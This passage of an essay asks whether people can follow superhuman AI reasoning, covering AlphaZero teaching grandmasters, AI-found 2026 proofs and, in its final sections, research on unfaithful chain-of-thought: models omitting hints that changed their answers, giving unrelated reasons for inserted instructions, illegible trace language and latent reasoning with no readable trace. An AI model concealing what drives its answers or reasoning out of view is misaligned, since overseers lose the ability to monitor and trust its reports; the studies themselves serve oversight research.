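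The study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. They might also have learned that the answer was usually a strange-looking move, which would raise their scores without teaching them any particular concept. But the scoring may have missed some learning, since the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the second test but chose a different one.

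The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then moved it back to a square it could have reached at once. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste a move. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing the calculations called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained how the advanced pawn would help White attack. The player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

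Another concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player hadn't learned the concept. The player had seen only a few examples, so this is very weak evidence of a permanent limit.

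The concepts are also hard to put into words. The journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes one concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warns that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do, so the study didn't test whether they could follow a stated explanation.

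### Michie's criteria and explanations that do harm

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging learning machines partly by what they can teach. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out, Michie distinguished three levels:

- A *weak* learner gets better at making predictions from data.
- A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as a list of rules.
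- An *ultra-strong* learner communicates what it has learned so well that people perform better than they would by studying the data on their own.

AlphaZero by itself is a weak learner, since it stores what it has learned as numbers in a network. The grandmaster study comes close to testing the ultra-strong level, but a full test would have needed a second group who studied the same puzzles without AlphaZero's answers.

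Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran the first successful test in 2018. Their program learned a rule about how objects are related and stated it in symbols. People couldn't reliably work out the rule from the examples alone, but they could apply it to new cases after reading it.

Explanations can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had people play a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with islands and resources in place of rows and columns. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. In a group of 58 online participants, half saw explanations based on these rules during training, and half saw only which moves were right.

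The rule for winning in two moves is to make two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty, and the opponent can block only one pair with their next move. People who saw this rule explained did better than those who taught themselves. The explanation for winning in one move made no difference, since finding the winning square is as easy as applying the rule. For wins in three moves, participants who saw the explanation got worse. That rule requires the player to make one pair, foresee the opponent's block and check that they can then make two pairs at once.

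The researchers conclude that an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and takes less effort to use than solving the problem from scratch, a range they call the "cognitive window". This is plausible, but they used the same participants both to estimate how complex a rule people could learn and to test whether that limit explained the results. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The harm appeared in a session of about an hour. Nearly any adult could learn to win noughts and crosses in three moves with a little more time, so a harmful explanation doesn't imply reasoning beyond human understanding.

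Language models might make good explanations easier to produce. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used several of them to turn learned rules into plain English. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that came closest to halving the number of possible faults. Among 144 participants, neither the models' explanations nor short ones written by experts helped significantly more than self-study. In a later analysis of the 56 people who had started well, only the experts' explanations helped with circuits.

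The team used 2025 models, and newer ones may explain things better. But language models acting as judges gave high ratings to the explanations that didn't help. They apparently rewarded detail and structure, while a short account of the main rule helped the learners who benefited. Finding out whether people can follow an explanation therefore requires testing it on people.

### How much of superhuman play have people learned?

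Judging by results, people have learned only a small share of superhuman play, though nobody has measured it. Professional Go players improved for about two years and then levelled off, and the best programs still beat them easily. The players seem to have learned mostly opening moves and general plans. Jeannot (2026) observes in *The Industrialization of Research* that even the strongest chess grandmasters can't always explain a program's choice in a complex position, and that they trust the move because the program wins.

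Much of the remaining gap may come from computing power rather than ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that superhuman skill can come from computing power, from new ways of using known ideas or from knowledge that people lack. Only the last two can be taught. In DeepMind's own tests in 2017, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 when it could look ahead and 3,055 when its network chose moves without looking ahead. The lower rating is slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015.

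A large part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage therefore came from looking ahead, which people also do, but far more slowly. Each step ("if I play here, you play there") is easy to follow, but no one could work through all of them during a game. In this respect, superhuman Go looks more like faster human-like reasoning than reasoning humans cannot follow. The network's judgement is harder to classify, because it combines a vast number of small calculations that may not have a short summary.

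People's success in learning from game programs may not carry over to other subjects. The rules of Go and chess are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and every game has a clear result. A player who doubts a program's move can try another and see how the program takes advantage of it. Programs can also generate any number of practice positions with answers. But a scientist trying to understand a machine's new theory might have only a few examples, and testing each prediction might take years.

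The players who learned the most were also experts who already shared a detailed vocabulary with their teachers. Schut and colleagues could teach with examples because grandmasters are very good at spotting what chess positions have in common. The researchers expect that other subjects may require a new language between people and machines. And Go players can win with moves they can't justify, so better results show only that people can use a machine's ideas. Readers of mathematics usually want to know why a result is true, not just be able to use it.

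## Can mathematicians follow the proofs that AI found in 2026?

In 2026, as in Go ten years earlier, machines gave correct answers and people had to work out why they were correct. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts about three famous open problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. Specialists already understand some of the 2026 proofs well, but for others, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they have only a computer's certificate and an outline.

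### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and the estimate would be off by at most roughly 10⁵⁰. The size of the error depends on the zeros of a formula called the zeta function, specifically those with a "real part" between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all have real part 0.5. A zero with real part 0.7 would allow an error of roughly 10⁷⁰. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that none has a real part above some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.9.

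OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October, along with 376 other results. Number theorists had worked through the proof within thirteen days, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It used no new concepts, although they had long expected that a proof would need them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The reasoning was therefore human-like in the sense that it combined ideas people already had but hadn't put together.

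However, these readers were better prepared than the readers of most AI proofs will be. Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who both worked on understanding the proof, had pioneered some of the techniques it uses.

Mathematicians have also begun to test such arguments on other problems. On 19 October Terence Tao published a sketch of a related proof, which rules out "Siegel zeroes", possible exceptions very close to 1 in relatives of the zeta function. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to explore such arguments through the "tenth discriminant" problem, which mathematicians settled in the 1960s. Trying an argument on a solved problem is a good way to learn what each part of the argument does. Tao wanted AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

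### New constructions

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates to 2009. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't find the answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. The experts needed weeks at most to do this.

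A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came out on the same day as the quasi-Riemann proof. A unique game is a colouring puzzle in which each rule links two items, and the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can easily find it by colouring one item, letting the rules determine the rest, and trying a different first colour if the rules clash. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from puzzles where no colouring obeys more than a few. This means that a fast method for telling them apart would also solve many other problems that few researchers expect to solve quickly.

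Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on this conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. This makes the proof the clearest case in 2026 of an AI proof based on a new idea.

People can learn ideas that were once new. Cardano avoided negative coefficients, but schoolchildren now use them. To recognise a construction as new, Moshkovitz had to understand enough of how it works to compare it with earlier attempts. That is less than following the whole proof, but it suggests that the idea is not beyond human understanding.

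### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that turn each point into another by applying polynomials to its coordinates. Suppose such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture said that it never sends two distant points to the same place either. (The exponential function does exactly this, since it separates nearby complex numbers but sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. It isn't a polynomial, however.)

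In July the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone who knows some calculus can check it by computing one determinant and substituting the points that collide. Weinreich (2026) observes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that it is much harder to see where the formula came from. Tao wrote a "digestion" to make the counterexample less mysterious, but disclosed that it reported thoughts an AI had generated while he was writing.

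Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, fears that mathematicians who pass on AI explanations of AI results will only be carrying messages. Weinreich compares them to the novice in a well-known chess trick, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is guaranteed at least one win or two draws just by relaying moves.

The comparison is a good objection to the idea that the world will need people to write explanations, but a weaker one to the idea that people can *follow* them. If readers of Tao's account could build a different counterexample without AI, they would understand this one, whoever had thought of the explanation. The novice would fail the equivalent test as soon as one of the grandmasters left. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared within a week of the counterexample, but Weinreich says they were often written with AI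 help, so we can't judge from them how much people had learned.

Weinreich also argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. If so, they lose one of their usual ways of coming to understand a proof when AI writes the paper, however clear the paper is.

### Three proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Euler equations do the same for fluids without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released AI-assisted proofs that several fluid equations, including Euler's, can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The same day, OpenAI announced a proof for Navier–Stokes with an outside force.

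Buckmaster explained the proof's main ideas to Tao over the phone, and Tao (2026) described them on Mastodon. The proof starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, rapidly varying correction in one place. The slow part of the flow makes the correction grow exponentially until it dominates, and the proof then adds an even finer correction. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach before AI systems used it. A specialist would start by understanding this strategy, but following every estimate takes much more work.

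OpenAI released a Lean proof and a written manuscript. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two don't correspond. The theorem is secure, because Lean checked a complete proof. But Lean checked a different argument from the one in the manuscript, so a mathematician who gets stuck reading the manuscript can't use the Lean check to rule out a mistake in the text.

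On 20 November, three more results appeared. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for Navier–Stokes. Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three proofs from most to least "digested". The Euler proof came first because the team had written a paper that people can read. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was already clear and its paper was readable, though it still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last because it was available only as Lean code.

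Experts had expected the Navier–Stokes strategy to work. The aim is to find a flow that repeats its own pattern at a smaller scale. Under the equations, a repeat half the size of the last takes a quarter of the time and has twice the speed. If the first cycle takes one second, all the cycles together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, so the speed doubles infinitely many times in that period. A computer finds a flow that almost does this, and the rest of the proof shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

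The three proofs on Tao's list provide a rough natural experiment, because they all came out on the same day and Alpöge worked on all of them with heavy use of AI. People understood the better-written proofs better that day, and the difference can't be due to how long each had been available. However, the Riemann argument also covers far more mathematics than the other two.

Buckmaster had a reason to put the Lean proof before the write-up. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that authors now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up in a form they can explain.

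### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The release contained 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Pagel notes that no human has read all the files.

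The proof passed its checks within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their statement addresses four ways in which a Lean proof can mislead:

- **The theorem may say the wrong thing.** Experts had already vetted Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
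- **The code may not run.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The code may prove some other theorem.** Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The proof may exploit a bug in Lean.** Several separately written checkers accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, as long as standard set theory is sound.

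Alpöge first said a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, then called that a joke and said most of it was probably unnecessary. Landymore's Futurism article of 28 November gives 60,000 pages. Both figures are for automatically generated text, so they don't show how short a written account could be.

The Lean version has already become much shorter. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of 300,000. The readable edition is about 57 times shorter than the original and proves exactly the same theorems, so it took five days to show that nearly all of the original length was avoidable. If the written version shrank in proportion, its 60,000 pages would become about 1,060. One person could read that in less than six months at ten pages per working day. This is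 only a rough guide, because Lean and prose don't shrink at the same rate.

A proof could run to 17 million lines and still be one that people can follow. In September, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which came to about 13 million lines according to Quanta Magazine. Many number theorists understand that proof. Andrew Wiles published the main argument in 1995, partly with Richard Taylor, in about 130 pages. The Lean version is longer mostly because it spells out tiny steps and builds up background that readers of the papers already know. The Riemann proof also has to build its background on top of Mathlib, so much of its code probably restates published mathematics.

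### What people know about the Riemann proof

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one Sergei Stepanov used around 1969 on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. That easier problem concerns the number of solutions to certain equations. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has the zero 3 twice. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero 50 times over, there are at most 20 solutions.

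Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. In place of the repeated zero, the new proof uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. According to Alpöge, Claude suggested that the chain for a sum over primes up to X should have about √X links, or around 100 for primes up to 10,000. Theta lifts are decades old, but using long chains of them in this way seems to be new.

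*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and also gives a three-sentence summary. Roughly, the proof works like this:

1. The theta lifts show that a certain sum over the primes stays small throughout some very long ranges of numbers, as far out as anyone likes.
2. A zero with real part above 0.5 would make the sum too large somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
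3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 0.5, so a zero at 0.3 would imply another at 0.7. Since there are none above 0.5, there are none below it.

Specialists understand the last two steps of the proof, but the first is difficult. Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. The guide works through the simplest case in full, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean code does prove the theorem without assuming anything. Readers of the guide can therefore see how the proof fits together, but not yet why its hardest part is true.

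Readers also need a broad background to follow the proof. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people know all of it, and Alpöge admits to having little mastery of some areas where Claude did the technical work. A group of specialists could cover it together. Tao sees an advantage in having a human author to ask, but Alpöge will first have to learn parts of the proof.

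Some evidence suggests that others can already extend the method. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) appeared nine days after the original. It proves a similar theorem for larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 where a and b are fractions, taking three published results as given. Applying an idea to a new case is normally the best evidence of understanding it. But Axiom Math is an AI company, so the paper may be evidence that its software can use the method, not that its staff can.

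### Masullo's human-written draft

On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different argument for the generalised Riemann hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft over twelve years without AI. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year to polish it.

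About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. The Taiwanese news article *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026) reports that by 25 November the mathematical physicist John Baez had pointed out that chapter 13, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. It also reports that Masullo agreed that the manuscript was nowhere near ready to submit and that the last few chapters contained a number of errors.

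The draft is therefore not yet a proof, though a repaired version might give people a second proof of the theorem. Baez thinks the approach is worth understanding even if it fails. Some AI agents sent to repair the draft gave up halfway and borrowed from the Alpöge–Claude proof instead. Even a 940-page argument written by a human may be wrong or take a long time to follow.

### Not yet explained, or impossible to explain?

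The table shows how far people had come with each result by 5 December.

| Result | Time since release | What people had to read | How far people follow it | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Over four months | A short formula | Easy to check, with an AI-aided account of its origin | Unclear |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Two months | A proof close to experts' own work | Experts have unpacked it | No new concepts |
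| Unique Games Conjecture | Two months | A proof with a Lean version | An expert could identify what was new | A new construction |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | About a month | A proof with a Lean certificate | Experts understand it | Unclear |
| Euler, no outside force | 15 days | A readable paper and Lean | The best digested of its day | Unclear |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | 15 days | A rough paper and Lean | The strategy is clear | An expected strategy |
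| Riemann hypothesis | 15 days | 17 million lines of Lean, later 300,000 | An outline, with the hardest part missing | A new use of theta lifts |

None of these cases shows that people *cannot* follow a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate, but mathematicians have had little time to study it, it has no proper write-up, and for its first five days it was far longer than it needed to be. Any one of these would be enough to keep people from following it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture filled only three fairly short papers, posted in 2002 and 2003, and experts still needed about three years to work through it. Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will also take years.

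When experts have identified the ideas behind AI proofs of famous problems, those ideas have mostly been familiar. Weinreich describes a smaller example, in which Ronnie Cheng proved a result in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and kept it private while an AI system called Danus attempted the same problem. Danus wrote an equivalent proof. The systems learned mathematics from human papers, so it isn't surprising that they reason with human concepts, though they seem to have unusual breadth and stamina.

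This may partly reflect which proofs experts chose to study. Pagel considers the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in 2026 mostly unintelligible to humans. A shortage of readers is a simpler explanation than ideas that nobody could learn, though some of the results may contain such ideas. If each of the 377 results from October took two specialists thirteen days, all of them would take about 39 working years.

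The evidence of a limit to human understanding would be stronger if people had shortened and rewritten a proof, and specialists had studied it for years, but it still contained a step they could check but couldn't teach.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by imagining the smallest map that needs five. They showed that such a map must contain at least one of more than 1,400 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer for about 1,200 hours to confirm that a map with any of these arrangements can be replaced by a smaller one that also needs five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest.

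People can follow the plan of the four color theorem's proof, and with enough patience they can follow any single arrangement in it, but nobody learns much from going through them all. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the number of arrangements to 633. Mathematicians still haven't found a proof without a long list of cases, and after half a century they have reason to suspect that there may not be one. The proof is hard to follow because it has so many cases, rather than because any of them contains a mysterious idea.

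The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), he wrote that mathematicians had always been able to read through and check a proof, whereas this one relied on a computer experiment. He thought relying on a computer was much like trusting Simon, an imaginary Martian genius who proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to write "Simon says" in place of the hard parts. The other Martian mathematicians accept this because Simon has always been right.

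Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, and that surveying it doesn't make it one. In his view, a computer gives them another way to find out. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) added that traditional proofs also contain long calculations, and that we also rely on experience when we trust a person to have done them correctly.

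These replies seem right, and they are stronger for Lean than they were for Appel and Haken's program. Simon offers only his word, whereas Alpöge published every step and programs by different authors checked them, so people have to trust software and hardware rather than Claude. A fault could mislead them only if it affected all of the checkers in the same way.

### De Toffoli and Duede on unread proofs

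The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026), in *After Math*, accept that a Lean proof makes a theorem certain, but deny that certainty is enough to solve a mathematical problem. They hold that a genuine proof must be both logical, meaning that a machine can check it, and intelligible, meaning that it gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. They compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

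They apply the standard in both directions. An inspiring argument with gaps can be worse than no argument, because it discourages others from working on a problem that seems solved. Masullo's draft might have had that effect if readers hadn't found its flaws so soon.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a later piece about the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They say mathematicians trust one another's papers in practice, but in principle anyone can check them. An unread Lean proof doesn't obviously fail this test. Someone reading 500 lines per working day could finish the readable edition in less than two and a half years. Alpöge's original would take about 136 years, but even that passes if "in principle" ignores the length of a human life.

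*Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* makes a more persuasive argument about what proofs are for. It discusses a 1999 essay by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could decide any mathematical question. Rav thought that proofs matter mainly because they carry methods, concepts and links to other problems, none of which come with a simple answer of true or false. This fits the Riemann hypothesis well. Almost every expert already believed it, so learning that it was true changed few minds.

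Knowing that a hypothesis is true can be useful even to people who can't say why it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, the test needs to try only the numbers up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 for a number n near 10¹⁰⁰. The test is now certain to be right, although nobody using it could explain why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have also proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the conclusions of those theorems are now certain too.

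So people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. Whether to call the Lean code a "proof" in the meantime is partly a choice of words. Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, oddly, the unchanged code could become a genuine proof next year, when somebody explains it. They could reasonably reply that a proof is always a proof *for* some community, but then the same code may be a proof for a few specialists long before it is one for everybody else.

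The choice of words may matter for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede point out that the institute, in writing about Navier–Stokes, says a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". The institute had not decided by early December whether to pay, and its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from before AI (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

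## Does a system's explanation show how it reached its answer?

Someone who follows an AI system's proof learns why the theorem is true, but may learn nothing about how the system found the proof. Mathematicians can accept this because they can check the proof without knowing how it was found. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the system reasons as people do, or whether the reasons it gives for its advice are the ones that produced the advice.

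In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the network didn't use it. The explanation a model gives the user can therefore differ from the network's computation, and the reasoning trace can differ from both.

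### Do traces mention what changed the answer?

A trace is faithful if it mentions what led to the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether traces are faithful by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They asked a model a question without a hint, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switched to C, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

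Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The team also trained a model on tasks where following a hint earned the reward. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of its traces.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without six types of hint, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. The type of hint mattered more than model size, which made little difference. Traces acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% when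 it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Young also counts every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, but some switches would probably have happened without it. In those cases there was no influence to acknowledge, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

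A hint like "the professor says C" is also so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. In 2025 the AI evaluator METR repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode, and found that the traces almost always showed the decoding. A trace is therefore more likely to leave out a simple influence than a long calculation that the model can't do without writing out the steps.

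People also leave simple influences out of their explanations, so a system that does this doesn't necessarily reason in a way humans can't follow. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and none mentioned its position.

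### From the trace to the user

A model may mention a hint in its trace but not tell the user about it in its final answer. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting text into the traces. They asked three models for lists that nearly always include Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They began the trace with a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that the model must leave Einstein out because it hates humans. Then they asked why Einstein was missing.

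| Model | Lists with the expected item, normally | Lists with it after the insertion | Explanations that acknowledged the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The inserted text changed most of the lists, so traces do influence answers. But the models usually gave an unrelated reason for the omission, such as including a variety of scientific fields. Training models not to write offensive things may partly explain this. When the inserted reason was milder (for example, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name), Qwen3-235B acknowledged it 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B 14%. Even then, a user who sees only the final explanation would often not learn the inserted reason.

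### Odd words and mixed languages

Some reasoning traces are hard to read. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it found passages of broken phrases and stray punctuation, including the words "Ear illusions", just before the model wrote its final code.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has read many traces from OpenAI's models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports from a podcast interview that during training, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became far more common in these traces than in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that the words are close to their usual meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to pin down. But "craft" tends to appear where the model stops working on the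 problem and starts putting together its answer for the user.

Reasoning traces probably drift from standard English because of how developers train models to reason. When a model learns by imitating examples, training corrects every word that differs from the example, which keeps its language close to ordinary writing. Later training rewards correct answers, and nothing in those rewards keeps the trace in standard English. Schoen compares the result to the notes people type into their phones for themselves.

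Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested this explanation on three small models using school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by imitation and five times by rewarding correct answers. They then asked other models to guess each trace's final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. For the two models that could barely solve the problems at first, the traces from reward training were harder to follow than those from imitation. The third model could already solve many of the problems, and its traces were about equally readable after either kind of training. This suggests that odd language appears when a model has to find a new way of working, rather than just use an ability it already has.

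The reward-trained versions of those first two models also read one another's traces less well than the imitation-trained versions did. Each seemed to have changed in a different way. But these models were very small by current standards, none of their traces were as garbled as GPT-5's, and the readers were other models rather than people.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that more capable models will have to become less readable. The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it defines drift as any difference between the probabilities of the model's text and those of human text. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time. A model that gets it wrong 1% of the time has drifted by at least 0.14 on this scale, and one that gets it wrong once in a million times has drifted by at least 1.06.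 The drift grows without limit as the errors disappear, even if every trace is in perfect English. So the theorem shows only the obvious point that a model can't be right more often than people while making as many mistakes as they do.

### Does the odd text help the model?

In *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, Arun Jose (2025) forced a model to answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning traces. Its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts apparently contributed to its answers. Yet when Jose had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. If unreadable language helped models reach better ideas, one would expect those attempts to be right more often.

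Text can also help a model even when it is unrelated to the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models simple problems, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers, and made them answer immediately. In some runs, the researchers inserted filler before the answer, such as a list of animals or the digits of π. The filler was the same for every question, so it held no information about the answer, but it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points.

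Filler text may help because the network does some arithmetic for each extra fragment of text and can use that arithmetic to work on the problem. In one model, the numbers that the network computed over a list of animals contained information about the correct answer. But in one multiplication test, the filler still helped after the researchers had blocked the network from connecting it to the question, so this can't be the whole explanation. The extra text may also just change how the network handles its input. In either case, the animal names have no hidden meaning for a reader to find, and the same may be true of some odd passages in real traces.

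### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

To write each fragment of text, a model computes a long list of numbers and uses it to choose the fragment. In an ordinary trace, it carries only that fragment forward as new text. A choice among 100,000 fragments holds at most about 17 bits. A list of 8,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, could hold 128,000 bits, roughly 7,700 times as much.

In 2024 researchers at Meta built Coconut, a method that skips choosing a word. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) explains that the model feeds the list of numbers back in as its next input and repeats this several times before returning to words. The lists "have no inherent textual interpretation", so there is no trace to read. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes how one list can hold several lines of reasoning at once. In a maze, for instance, a list might represent two passages together, whereas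 a written trace usually explores one and then the other.

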